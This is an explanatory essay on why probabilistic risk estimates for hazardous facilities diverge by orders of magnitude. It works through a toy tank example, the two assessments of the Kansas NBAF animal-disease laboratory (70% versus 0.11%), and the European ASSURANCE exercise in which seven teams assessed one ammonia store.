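# Why quantitative risk estimates for hazardous facilities differ by orders of magnitude, and what follows for AI

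## How the probability of a serious accident is calculated

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a dangerous facility will have a serious accident. Analysts break the accident into steps, give each step a probability, and combine the probabilities into a frequency of harm, such as one toxic release in 10,000 years. Chemical engineers call it quantitative risk analysis. Regulators and operators use the method for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, spacecraft and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and researchers are now trying to adapt it to advanced AI systems.

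The worst accidents happen too rarely for analysts to estimate their probability by counting them, since nobody can watch one chemical store for 100,000 years. But pumps seize up, power lines fail and operators miss alarms fairly often, so an analyst can roughly estimate the probability of each failure and combine these estimates to calculate the probability of a serious accident. Competent teams assessing the same facility can get results that differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Two official assessments of one laboratory in Kansas, for example, gave probabilities of 70% and 0.11%. Engineers measure such gaps in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The simple arithmetic behind the estimates shows how gaps this large can arise.

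By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had ways of calculating the odds of complex chains of equipment failure, and engineers first applied them to a whole nuclear power plant in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, according to the historian Thomas Wellock in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*. NASA did not complete a full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the Space Shuttle until 1995, according to *Modeling the Risk of U.S. Offshore Oil & Gas Exploration-Well Drilling* (Boyer, Cross and colleagues, 2018).

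### From a starting event to an accident

An analyst first chooses the outcome to avoid, which for a reactor is usually damage to the fuel in the core. The analyst then lists the events that could start an accident ("initiating events"), such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimates how often each happens. For each initiating event, the analyst works out which combinations of further failures would lead to the bad outcome. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the analyst then multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure sequence and adds up the results for all sequences that end in the same outcome.

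Industries define starting events differently. Boyer and colleagues describe reactor analysts working from generic lists of starting events for each reactor type. The Shuttle model instead began with "launch" and followed the flight through its phases, so a part lost during ascent could become the starting event of an accident during descent.

An event tree is a diagram that follows one starting event through the success or failure of each safeguard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* describes a version in which each path ends in either a safe recovery or core damage.

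In a hypothetical plant, the normal controls allow a tank of toxic liquid to fill too high ten times a year. An alarm should prompt an operator to close the inlet by hand. If that fails, an automatic valve should cut the flow, and if the valve fails too, an overflow pipe should carry the excess to a spare tank. Any one of these safeguards is enough to prevent a spill, so of the eight possible combinations of success and failure, only the one in which all three fail leads to a spill.

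If each safeguard fails once in 100 times, the tank spills 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. If each fails once in 10 times, the tank spills 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year, or once in 100 years.

| The overfilling gets past | Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 | Each safeguard fails 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| the normal controls | 10 times a year | 10 times a year |
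| the alarm and operator | once in 10 years | once a year |
| the automatic valve as well | once in 1,000 years | once in 10 years |
| the overflow pipe as well (a spill) | once in 100,000 years | once in 100 years |

Changing each input by no more than a factor of ten changed the calculated probability by a factor of a thousand. Each additional safeguard in the series would multiply the gap by another factor of ten, provided all the errors are in the same direction.

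For equipment, a figure such as 1 in 100 often comes from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The analyst takes the failure from the event tree and joins its causes with logical connectors, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree* lists as AND, OR and "M out of N" (for cases such as a system that fails once two of its three pumps are down). Suppose the automatic valve fails to cut the flow if the level sensor reads too low (probability 0.005), if the valve sticks (0.004), or if the mains power is off (0.01) and the backup battery is also flat (0.1). The analyst multiplies the probabilities joined by AND, which gives 0.001 for the loss of all power. The analyst then adds the probabilities joined by OR, which is a close approximation when they are small: 0.005 + 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.01, or 1 in 100.

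Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01, though, assumes that the first failure has no bearing on the second. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is a conditional probability, the chance of B once A has already happened. Suppose the alarm takes its reading from the same level sensor as the automatic valve. Half of the alarm's failures (0.005 out of 0.01) then come from the sensor, and the other half from operators who do not act. Once the alarm has failed, there is about an even chance that the sensor is to blame, and in that case the valve will not close either. The conditional probability for the valve is therefore about 0.5, and the tank spills 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 times a year. That is once in 2,000 years instead of once in 100,000, even though each safeguard on its own still fails only once in 100 times. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training*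 has a plainer example: two valves of similar design, doing the same duty in the same environment, are likelier to fail together than their separate failure rates imply.

### Years, lifetimes and operations

One spill in 100 years is a frequency. People often want to know something slightly different, such as the chance of a spill at any time in the forty years that the tank will stand. Let r be the probability of at least one accident in a year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − r, the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T, and so the probability of at least one accident in T years is

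1 − (1 − r)^T.

The US Geological Survey's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of a home with a 1% chance of flooding each year, which has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over forty years, the tank's chance of a serious accident is 0.04% with the optimistic inputs and 33% with the pessimistic ones. That gap is about 830-fold, slightly smaller than the gap between the yearly figures, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

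When r × T is small, simple multiplication gives nearly the same answer. For larger values it overestimates the risk. A 1% yearly risk over a century comes to 63%, while multiplication gives 100%. The formula can also be rearranged to find the yearly risk, as r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T), so a 10% chance over forty years is about 0.26% a year. These calculations assume that r stays the same from year to year and that a year without an accident gives no information about the next. A corroding tank would not fit these assumptions, because its risk rises as it ages.

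The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2013 glossary of risk terms gives "frequency" and "probability" as an example of words that people incorrectly use interchangeably. Unlike a probability, a frequency can be greater than one, such as ten overfillings a year. The distinction hardly matters for rare accidents, since a frequency of 0.01 a year corresponds to a yearly probability of 0.00995.

Leaving out the unit matters much more. For something that will operate for thirty years, a risk of "1 in 100" per lifetime means a 1% chance of an accident over that period. The same figure per year means a 26% chance, and per launch, with five launches a year, it means a 78% chance. NASA and the nuclear industry both have good reasons for their units. Boyer and colleagues report that NASA sets its limits on the loss of a crew per mission, while reactor analysts count core damage per year of operation.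 But a reader cannot tell which is more dangerous without converting the two numbers to the same period and the same amount of activity.

Risk estimates also have to measure the same harm to be comparable. For a nuclear reactor, a Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often the core will be damaged, Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material will escape, and Level 3 estimates the health effects and economic losses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the uncertainty grows with each level, partly because wind and weather start to affect the results.

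### Chance and ignorance

Even if everyone agreed that the tank spills once in 100 years on average, nobody could say in which year it will spill. This uncertainty comes from chance variation (aleatory uncertainty), and no amount of study removes it. Uncertainty about whether the true average is once in 100 years or once in 100,000 comes from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and better evidence can reduce it.

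The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix on the Space Shuttle, uses a thought experiment to separate the frequency of accidents from an analyst's uncertainty about it. If the Shuttle were launched many thousands of times, some fraction of the launches would end with the loss of the vehicle. That fraction is a property of the Shuttle, but nobody knows its value. An analyst can offer a curve that shows how plausible each possible value is, given the evidence so far. When two teams' estimates for the same tank differ by a factor of a thousand, the difference comes from their curves, not from chance.

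*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) splits lack of knowledge into three types. One, parameter uncertainty, is doubt about the input numbers, such as whether the valve sticks 4 or 40 times in 1,000. Analysts usually give each input a range of values and recalculate the result many times with values drawn from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

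Treating uncertain inputs as independent can understate the risk when several of them rest on the same data. Suppose an analyst thinks each of the tank's three safeguards is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. If the three rates are independent, the average is about one spill in 600 years. If they all come from one source, either all three are 1 in 100 or all three are 1 in 10, and the average rises to one spill in 200 years. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and it is one reason errors in different inputs may not cancel out.

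Model uncertainty is doubt about the structure that combines the numbers. It arises where experts can represent something in several ways and none is clearly more correct. For example, it may be unclear whether a reactor needs one pump or two to survive a given accident. The answer changes the structure of the fault tree, so putting a range around a pump's failure rate doesn't account for this uncertainty.

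Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the analysis has left out. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant's analysis may not cover earthquakes or accidents during shutdown, and PRAs typically leave out the effects of ageing and of how an organisation is run. Others are things nobody has thought of. The method can add up only the sequences analysts have listed, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that it assumes analysts can broadly identify the ways of failing in advance.

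According to Drouin and colleagues, the methods for handling uncertainty about parameters are fairly mature, but analysts typically respond to doubt about how to model something by picking one approach. The range that an assessment gives around its result therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about the parameters, and it can look narrow while leaving out the larger doubts.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, added "operational" uncertainty to this list. It comes from the analysts' choice of database, where they draw the boundary of the study, how much time they have, and their previous work. In Lauridsen and colleagues' experience, different people running the same computer code could get significantly different results. This seems right, and it means that two teams' estimates may differ because one team made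 a worse choice, even where the science is settled.

### Where the large differences come in

Three inputs account for most of the very large gaps between estimates, and the tank example has all of them. One is human error. The operator in the example misses the alarm once in 200 times. This is a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task when called on to do it. Analysts estimate such figures using human reliability analysis, which relies on judgements about training, procedures and the conditions the person will face. Human error matters more in some systems than in others. Reactors and launch vehicles automate the first response to many emergencies because people would be too slow, but Boyer and colleagues point out that the crew of a drilling rig has to notice that oil or gas is entering the well, sometimes from small signs that build up over hours.

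Another is dependence, where one failure makes another more likely, as with the shared sensor. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components or safeguards.

The last choice is which assumptions to test. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes an assumption to see how much the result changes. Drouin and colleagues list the treatment of common-cause failures and of operator errors among the assumptions that call for this. In the earlier example, the estimate was one spill in 100,000 years if the safeguards were independent. Doubling the chance that the valve sticks changes this to one in about 71,000 years. Assuming the operator misses one alarm in 10 instead of one in 200 changes it to one in about 9,500 years, and allowing for the shared sensor changes it to one in 2,000. An analyst who tested only the valve assumption would conclude in good faith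 that the estimate was robust.

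## One laboratory, two official estimates: 70% and 0.11%

The Kansas laboratory is the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, which the US Department of Homeland Security planned to build on Kansas State University's campus in Manhattan, Kansas. It was to replace the Plum Island Animal Disease Center in New York, where scientists have studied livestock diseases since 1954. It would be the fourth laboratory in the world able to handle large animals at biosafety level 4, the strictest containment level.

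The argument was mostly about foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, pigs and sheep. The United Kingdom culled more than six million animals during its 2001 outbreak. Pendell, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Assessment of FMDv Releases*, put the losses at $10 billion to $12 billion. They also counted 14 known or suspected escapes of the virus from laboratories around the world in 50 years, so the worry about an escape had some basis.

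Kansas is a hub of the American cattle trade, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had doubts about the Department's analysis of how far an escaped virus might spread. Congress therefore ordered a risk assessment specific to the site. According to the *Summary* (2012) by the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, Congress also asked the Council to review the assessment and blocked construction spending until the review was complete. The review was critical, so Congress ordered an updated assessment and a second review on the same terms. Both assessments covered only accidents, not deliberate releases.

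### The 2010 assessment

Only about 15% of the design was complete at the time of the first assessment. The analysts considered four ways the virus could escape: through the air, in liquid waste, in solid waste, and on "fomites", which are objects such as boots or tools that can carry the virus. They concluded that human error would be the most likely cause of a release and fomites the most likely route. They also concluded that the laboratory would pose "extremely low risk" compared with the risk of the virus reaching American livestock from an outside source.

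The analysts had not added up their figures over the laboratory's expected life of 50 years. The closing chapter of the National Academies' 2010 review, *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*, covered the whole period using the Department's own estimates. It put the chance of an escape causing an infection outside the laboratory at nearly 70%, with a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The reviewers also objected that the analysts had never estimated the chance of the virus arriving from elsewhere, so they had nothing to compare the laboratory's risk with.

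A 70% risk over 50 years can correspond to a small risk each year. Two scenarios made up the total. In one, the virus leaves on a fomite (a contaminated object). In the other, which contributed about half of the risk, a worker without a respirator breathes it in and carries it out in the nose or throat. If each scenario has a 1.2% chance of causing an outbreak in any one year, or about once in 83 years, each has a 45% chance over 50 years. The chance of at least one outbreak is then 1 − (0.55 × 0.55), or 70%.

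The 2010 committee thought the true risk "could well be significantly higher". The analysts had not considered the daily washing of the animal pens, which would throw virus into the air and load the filters with dust and dander. The early design left out a second set of high-efficiency air filters, for reasons of practicality and cost. Large numbers of sick animals would pass through the university's veterinary clinics next door, and staff would move between the new laboratory and other research buildings. The analysts had modelled the spread of escaped virus in only seven states, and had assumed that officials could cull 120 to 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe.

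The committee still found the models appropriate, agreed with the conclusions about human error and fomites, and called the assessment "a solid starting point", given how quickly the team had produced it. Its formal verdict was that the assessment reached many legitimate conclusions but was "not entirely adequate or valid".

### The 2012 update

The Department published its update in February 2012, when the design was about 65% complete. The analysts now considered 142 possible accidents. They followed each one through an event tree and estimated how much virus would get past each safeguard when it worked and when it failed. They put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at about 0.11%, or 1 in 46,000 a year, according to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012).

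The most likely cause of a release also changed. It was human error in 2010, but in the update, earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than any failure in the laboratory's day-to-day operation.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% | about 640 |
| Per year | 2.4% | 0.0022% | about 1,100 |
| Per year, operational causes only | 2.4% | about 0.0001% | roughly 20,000 |

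The last row leaves out natural disasters. If they are 20 times likelier than operational causes, then operational causes account for one part in 21 of the total, or about one release in a million years. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because both scenarios behind the 70% were operational. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, also converted the 70% to 2.4% a year. The ratios and the 0.0001% are calculated from the published numbers and do not appear in the National Research Council's conclusions. The last ratio is only approximate, because "about 20" is a rounded figure.

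The two estimates measure slightly different events. The 70% is the chance of a release that infects animals and starts an outbreak. The 0.11% is the chance of a release, and some of the 142 accidents would let virus out without infecting anything. Because not every release causes an outbreak, converting the 0.11% to the chance of an outbreak would lower it and widen the gap.

Public accounts blurred the distinction. Infection Control Today's *DHS Issues Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab* (2012), a reprint of the National Research Council's news release, gives 0.11% as the chance of a release leading to an infection, which would make the two figures more comparable. KCUR's *NBAF's Real Risk Still Anyone's Guess*, a local radio report, gave 70% as the chance of pathogens escaping and reported widespread disagreement about what the assessments meant. Whichever way the 0.11%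 is defined, the difference in definitions doesn't explain why it is so much lower than 70%.

### What moved the number

Some of the fall in the estimate probably reflected a real reduction in risk. The Department of Homeland Security attributed the low risk to improvements in the design, operating plans and response practices since 2010. The new design had fully redundant systems for exhaust air and waste, which addressed the earlier complaint about the filters. Pendell and colleagues also report that the later building design would withstand winds of 228 miles per hour, up from 90 for the initial design.

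The 2012 committee examined the plans. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* describes a design that adopted the solutions used in the newest high-containment laboratories and improved on some of them. The committee accepted that the better design might explain some of the reduction in risk, but gave no figure.

The analysts also assumed that staff dealing with infected animals, alive or dead, would now always wear an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters the air. In the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012), the committee suspected that the Department had added this rule because the scenario without respirators contributed half of the 70%. Finding the largest risk and removing it is a good use of a risk assessment, but removing this scenario altogether would only halve the yearly risk, from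 2.4% to 1.2%. Respirators don't reduce the other half, which comes from virus on fomites such as boots. That half also had to fall by a factor of more than 10,000 to fit the update's figure for operational causes.

Respirators do not always work, either. The analysts assumed a failure rate of 2.5% and cited a study of respirator use in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. According to the committee, the failure rate in that study was around 75%, thirty times the assumed rate. The committee also says the analysts took a published failure rate of about 25% for badly fitting masks and divided it by ten, reasoning that the laboratory would require masks to fit. Controlled laboratory tests may have given the 2.5% some support, but they did not allow for things like head movement, and handling large animals is hard physical work.

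The committee doubted that the respirators were necessary. Several institutes that study foot-and-mouth disease had considered them and decided against them. Their animal carers shower and decontaminate after working in infected rooms, then enter uninfected ones the next day without infecting the healthy animals. Experiments at Plum Island and at Pirbright in England, published between 2003 and 2010, found that for a couple of strains, showering and changing clothes was enough to stop workers spreading the virus. The analysts relied instead on studies from 1969 and 1970. If the later experiments are a good guide, the 2010 assessment probably overestimated the risk from the respirator scenario, which would have made the 70% too high. The committee did not draw this conclusion, and most of the omissions that its predecessor found in 2010 would have made the estimate too low.

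#### How much virus there is to escape

For spills and similar accidents, the analysts assumed a virus concentration of 36,000 infectious units per millilitre. The National Research Council called this too low by a factor of at least 100 for the most common daily task, growing the virus in cell cultures. It gave typical concentrations of 100,000 to 10 million, and occasionally 100 million. Those figures are about 3 to 2,800 times the assumed value, so "at least 100" fits the upper part of the range better than the lower part. The analysts had used only studies of cattle thyroid cells, because they considered these the most sensitive for measuring the virus. Their sole reference for this dated from 1966, and researchers have since switched to other cells.

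There was a similar problem with airborne virus. The analysts used two studies of the virus animals exhale, which covered only two of its types, and omitted at least four others with much higher concentrations. They also left out virus from urine, faeces, saliva and feed dust.

It is unclear how much of this affected the 0.11% estimate. Putting a hundred times more virus in a flask makes a spill a hundred times larger, but not a hundred times more likely. The committee still listed the amount of virus among the reasons for the very low probabilities, along with human error and dependence.

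#### Workers and safeguards

The two assessments differ most on human error. The 2010 analysts considered it the most likely cause of a release, and that year's committee agreed. The 2012 assessment used error rates so low that operational accidents added little to the estimated risk. For at least one pathway, the analysts assumed that the Kansas staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities. The National Research Council found little justification for this. The rates did not appear to come from published studies or from experience, although the Department could have looked at how often people made mistakes in the comparable laboratories it already ran, including Plum Island.

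Better training might reduce errors, but the low error rates depended on procedures and training that nobody could yet examine. The Department had not written the detailed operating procedures or emergency plans, and the assessment omitted the Department's plans for training staff, which Congress had specifically required.

The analysts then multiplied the probabilities as though the events were all independent. But a worker in a hurry, for instance, might both fit the respirator badly and cut short the shower on the way out. The committee said that ignoring such connections could lead analysts to seriously underestimate the total risk and misrank its causes.

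Other simplifications made the safeguards look better than they were likely to be. The analysts treated each system as either working perfectly or not working at all, so the model left out cases such as a steriliser killing most of the virus without setting off an alarm. They also omitted some steps from the event trees, such as power failures and leaks outside the containment area. The committee thought the list of 142 accidents was nearly complete but was not confident that it included every critical route. The Department's only explanation of how it chose the accidents was that it had asked experts.

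As in the tank example, modest errors in several inputs can multiply into a very large gap between estimates, an effect the National Research Council warned about. Its committee found that the analysts had sometimes chosen the value that gave the lowest risk when other data gave a higher risk, yet called their values conservative.

The committee found no comprehensive sensitivity analysis showing which inputs mattered most. It also could not reproduce many of the results, because the Department had presented its data and methods unevenly, so it could not determine how much the Department had underestimated the risk. For the same reason, outsiders cannot determine exactly how much each cause contributed to the gap between the two estimates.

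### Where the update overstated the risk

Not every error made the laboratory look safer. The analysts had named earthquakes as the likeliest cause of a release, in a part of Kansas that has relatively few of them. Part of the explanation is technical. Tall buildings respond most to slow shaking, and low, stiff buildings to quick shaking. The laboratory would be a low building, but the analysts used figures for ground motion with a period of one second when a shorter period, such as 0.2 seconds, would have suited it better. This made the chance of exceeding the chosen level of shaking about 20 times too high. (This 20 has nothing to do with the earlier one, which compared natural disasters with operational causes.)

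The analysts also failed to allow for the building's strength. Engineers usually do this with a fragility curve, which gives the chance of damage at each level of shaking or wind. In its conclusions, the committee said that without one, the analysts overestimated the chance of a release in an earthquake by perhaps several orders of magnitude. The committee was more careful in its detailed chapter on accident modelling, where it noted that the quick shaking is rarer but does more damage, and that only a structural analysis could settle the overall effect.

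The National Research Council considered the estimates of tornado wind speeds state of the art, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same approach for power plant design. The weak step was estimating how much virus those winds would release. The analysts assumed that no virus would escape in winds of up to 228 miles per hour and that all of it would escape somewhere above 260, without studying how the building would fail. The committee also thought the resulting probability was too high.

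These errors matter for the total because natural disasters made up about 95% of it. If the estimate for all natural disasters, not only earthquakes, was 20 times too high, correcting it would reduce the total about tenfold, to one release in roughly 480,000 years. Operational accidents would then have to be about 20 times more likely than the analysts thought to bring the total back to one in 46,000 years. So someone who corrected only the earthquakes and tornadoes would get an even lower total, which would be less accurate if the committee's view of human error is right.

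### The verdict and the Department's reply

The 2012 committee called the update "a substantial improvement" on the first assessment. It approved of the event trees and found the general approach clear and conventional. It objected mainly to the numbers that went into the models. It judged that the update underestimated the risk overall, was "technically inadequate in critical respects", and was not a sufficient basis for judging the laboratory's risks.

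The committee also argued that the "vanishingly small" estimates were out of line with most modern, complex industrial systems. This is a reasonable warning sign, but it carries less weight than the specific errors because, as the committee acknowledged, there are few comparable laboratories to check the figures against.

In its public account of the review, the Department of Homeland Security quoted the praise for the models and the design and left out the finding of technical inadequacy. It described the criticisms as questions about "the assumptions used to capture the uncertainties of risk" and promised to address them as it continued to assess the laboratory. It also correctly pointed out that the reviewers had not assessed operational safety. The committee had acknowledged this, saying that a poor risk assessment does not mean that the building is badly designed.

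The underlying disagreement between the Department and the committee was about how much credit to give to planned safety measures. The Department counted the benefits of procedures, surveillance and emergency measures that it expected to have in place when the laboratory opened, which it had scheduled for October 2020. The committee replied that many of these did not exist yet and that some would depend on money Congress might not provide. Both could be right in a sense. If the other inputs were sound, 0.11% might describe a laboratory where everyone followed the plan, but the decision-makers needed an estimate for the laboratory they were likely to get.

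The reviewers offered no estimate to replace the two they had criticised. Klotz and Sylvester, who argue for a ban on some research with potential pandemic viruses, treated the 2010 figure of 2.4% a year as a worst case. They also made a separate estimate from reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which listed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year, roughly a twelfth of the 2010 figure and 90 times the 2012 one. This estimate does not settle which figure is right, because it covers infections of workers at many kinds of laboratory, not outbreaks among cattle, and rests on only four cases.

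## What happens when several teams assess the same chemical plant

The two Kansas assessments are an imperfect test of how far competent analysts disagree, because the building's design changed between them and the Department of Homeland Security wanted it approved. A European project called ASSURANCE was a fairer test. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams each assessed the same ammonia store, and none had a stake in whether it looked safe or dangerous.

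*ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) lists the participants as the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the University of Bologna, and research institutes from France, Greece, the Netherlands and Finland. They assessed a real ammonia store that supplies a fertiliser factory. Ships unload liquid ammonia at −33°C into a 15,000-tonne tank. Ten smaller tanks each hold 100 tonnes under pressure, and ammonia also arrives by pipeline and truck. All the teams received the same documents and visited the site once, for two days. They could then send in questions, and every team received the answers. The owner wanted the store to stay anonymous, so the organisers invented its surroundings and weather.

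Each team first made its own list of hazards. All seven teams then assessed the same eleven accidents, and six estimated how often each accident would happen. Lauridsen and colleagues, who coordinated the project, published both the teams' first estimates of these frequencies and their estimates after agreeing on some common assumptions. A frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year means once in a million years.

| Rupture of | First round, per year | Highest ÷ lowest | Rerun, per year | Highest ÷ lowest |
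|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch pipe feeding the site | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 42 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe to the factory | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 |
| 10-inch discharge pipe | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 |
| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 |
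| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.0 × 10⁻³ | 615 |
| Truck unloading arm | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 14,000 |
| Refrigerated tank | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 50 |
| Pressurised tank | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 |
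| Ship's tank | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 250 |
| Truck's tank | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,100 |

In the first round, estimates for the 10-inch pipe ranged from one rupture in 50 million years to one in 2,500 years. Estimates for the unloading arm, the jointed pipe that connects a truck to the plant, ranged from once in 6.7 million years to once in 270 years.

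### Where the first gaps came from

A simple way to estimate how often a pipe ruptures is to multiply its failure rate per metre by its length and by the share of the year it is in use. The published assumptions for the 10-inch pipe are detailed enough to reproduce three of the teams' results.

| | Failures per metre per year | Length | Time in use | Product, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 m | 20 hours a year | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
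| Team 5 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 800 m | all year | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Team 7 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 900 m | all year | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The teams reported frequencies of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Teams 4 and 7 used break rates per metre of pipe that differ only by a factor of two, but their pipe lengths differ by a factor of nine and their hours in use by a factor of 438. Team 3 got the highest frequency, 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, for only ten metres of pipe, because it included external damage, such as a vehicle hitting the pipe, which outweighed every other cause.

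The confusion about length arose because the eleven accidents came from the list of team 6, which did not estimate frequencies. Team 6 considered what would happen if a pipe broke at a certain point, so its descriptions gave the point but not the length of the pipe. The other teams needed a length to estimate frequencies, and each chose its own.

The hours in use are a fact about the plant that its staff presumably knew. Lauridsen and colleagues therefore attribute some of the disagreement to the teams' limited contact with staff during the exercise, rather than to risk analysis in general. That seems fair for an existing store, but it is less reassuring for a facility like the Kansas laboratory, which had no staff to ask because it had not been built yet.

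Other causes of disagreement would be harder to resolve with a phone call. The teams took their failure rates from a pool of 18 sources, including handbooks for offshore platforms and nuclear power stations and two British studies of one industrial area, from 1978 and 1981. The choice of source mattered a great deal for the ship unloading arm. One team's figure implied that the arm ruptures once in about 600,000 ship visits, another's once in about 150,000, and two teams used once in about 17,000. The last two teams got identical estimates, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year, because they had used the same failure rate, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

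Even teams that used the same source could disagree. Two teams consulted the same source for the big refrigerated tank, but one took a rupture rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the other took 1 × 10⁻⁸. The fifty-fold difference is probably because the first team described it as a tank with a protective outer shell and the second described it as a "full containment" tank.

The teams also defined the accident differently. Some took "catastrophic rupture" to mean that the tank vanishes and releases everything into the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank breaks but the outer concrete wall holds the liquid, so that ammonia only evaporates through the damaged roof. One team assumed a hole in 40% of the roof. For still night-time weather, estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill about 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres, a difference that matters for deciding where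 to allow housing. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the project, above any of the failure rates. The different definitions also make the frequencies harder to compare. Team 3 estimated that a rupture would occur once in a million years, and one that spills over the concrete wall once in 25 million. A team that assesses the milder accident should get a higher frequency and a smaller cloud, so some of the gap in frequency would cancel out in the final risk.

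### What agreeing on assumptions achieved

For the rerun, the organisers specified that every pipe was ten metres long and that three of the five were in use for 8,000 hours a year. They also specified eight ships and ten trucks a year, with two of the ten pressurised tanks in use. The range of estimates for the 10-inch pipe shrank from 20,000-fold to less than six-fold.

The teams agreed more closely in the rerun largely because the length and the hours were fixed. That left little except the failure rate per metre to disagree about, and many of the teams used the same one. Ten metres at 10⁻⁷ failures per metre per year, in use for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, gives 9 × 10⁻⁷ failures a year, which is what three of the six teams reported for the 8-inch pipe. The rerun shows that the teams could follow the same method, but not whether the method is right. If the 10-inch pipe carries ammonia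 for only 20 hours a year, as team 4 had first assumed, then the agreed 8,000 hours makes all the new estimates for that pipe about 400 times too high.

The Dutch solution is to prescribe by law one version of one computer model with fixed settings. Pasman and Fabiano, in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments*, make a similar objection to this, calling it "scientifically unsatisfactory" because it reduces the user's influence on the results without making them more realistic.

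Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the ranges were now mostly one to two orders of magnitude, with the truck unloading arm as the only exception. But in their own figures, only seven of the eleven ranges are within a factor of 100. Besides the truck arm, the ship arm (615-fold), the ship's tank (about 250-fold) and the truck's tank (about 3,100-fold) also exceed it.

The range for the truck's tank actually became twenty times wider, because team 5 raised its estimate from 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The project's summary does not explain this change. The first figure matches a tank that fails 6.5 times in a million years and is on site for ten hours a year. Using the agreed 15 hours should have raised it only to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The new figure is much closer to the rate for a tank that is on site all year, so the team may have forgotten to adjust for the short visits. With 1.1 × 10⁻⁸,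 the range would be about 80-fold, and the organisers' summary would be nearly right. If this was a slip, one missed step changed the team's result by a factor of more than 400, and the error went into the final report without comment.

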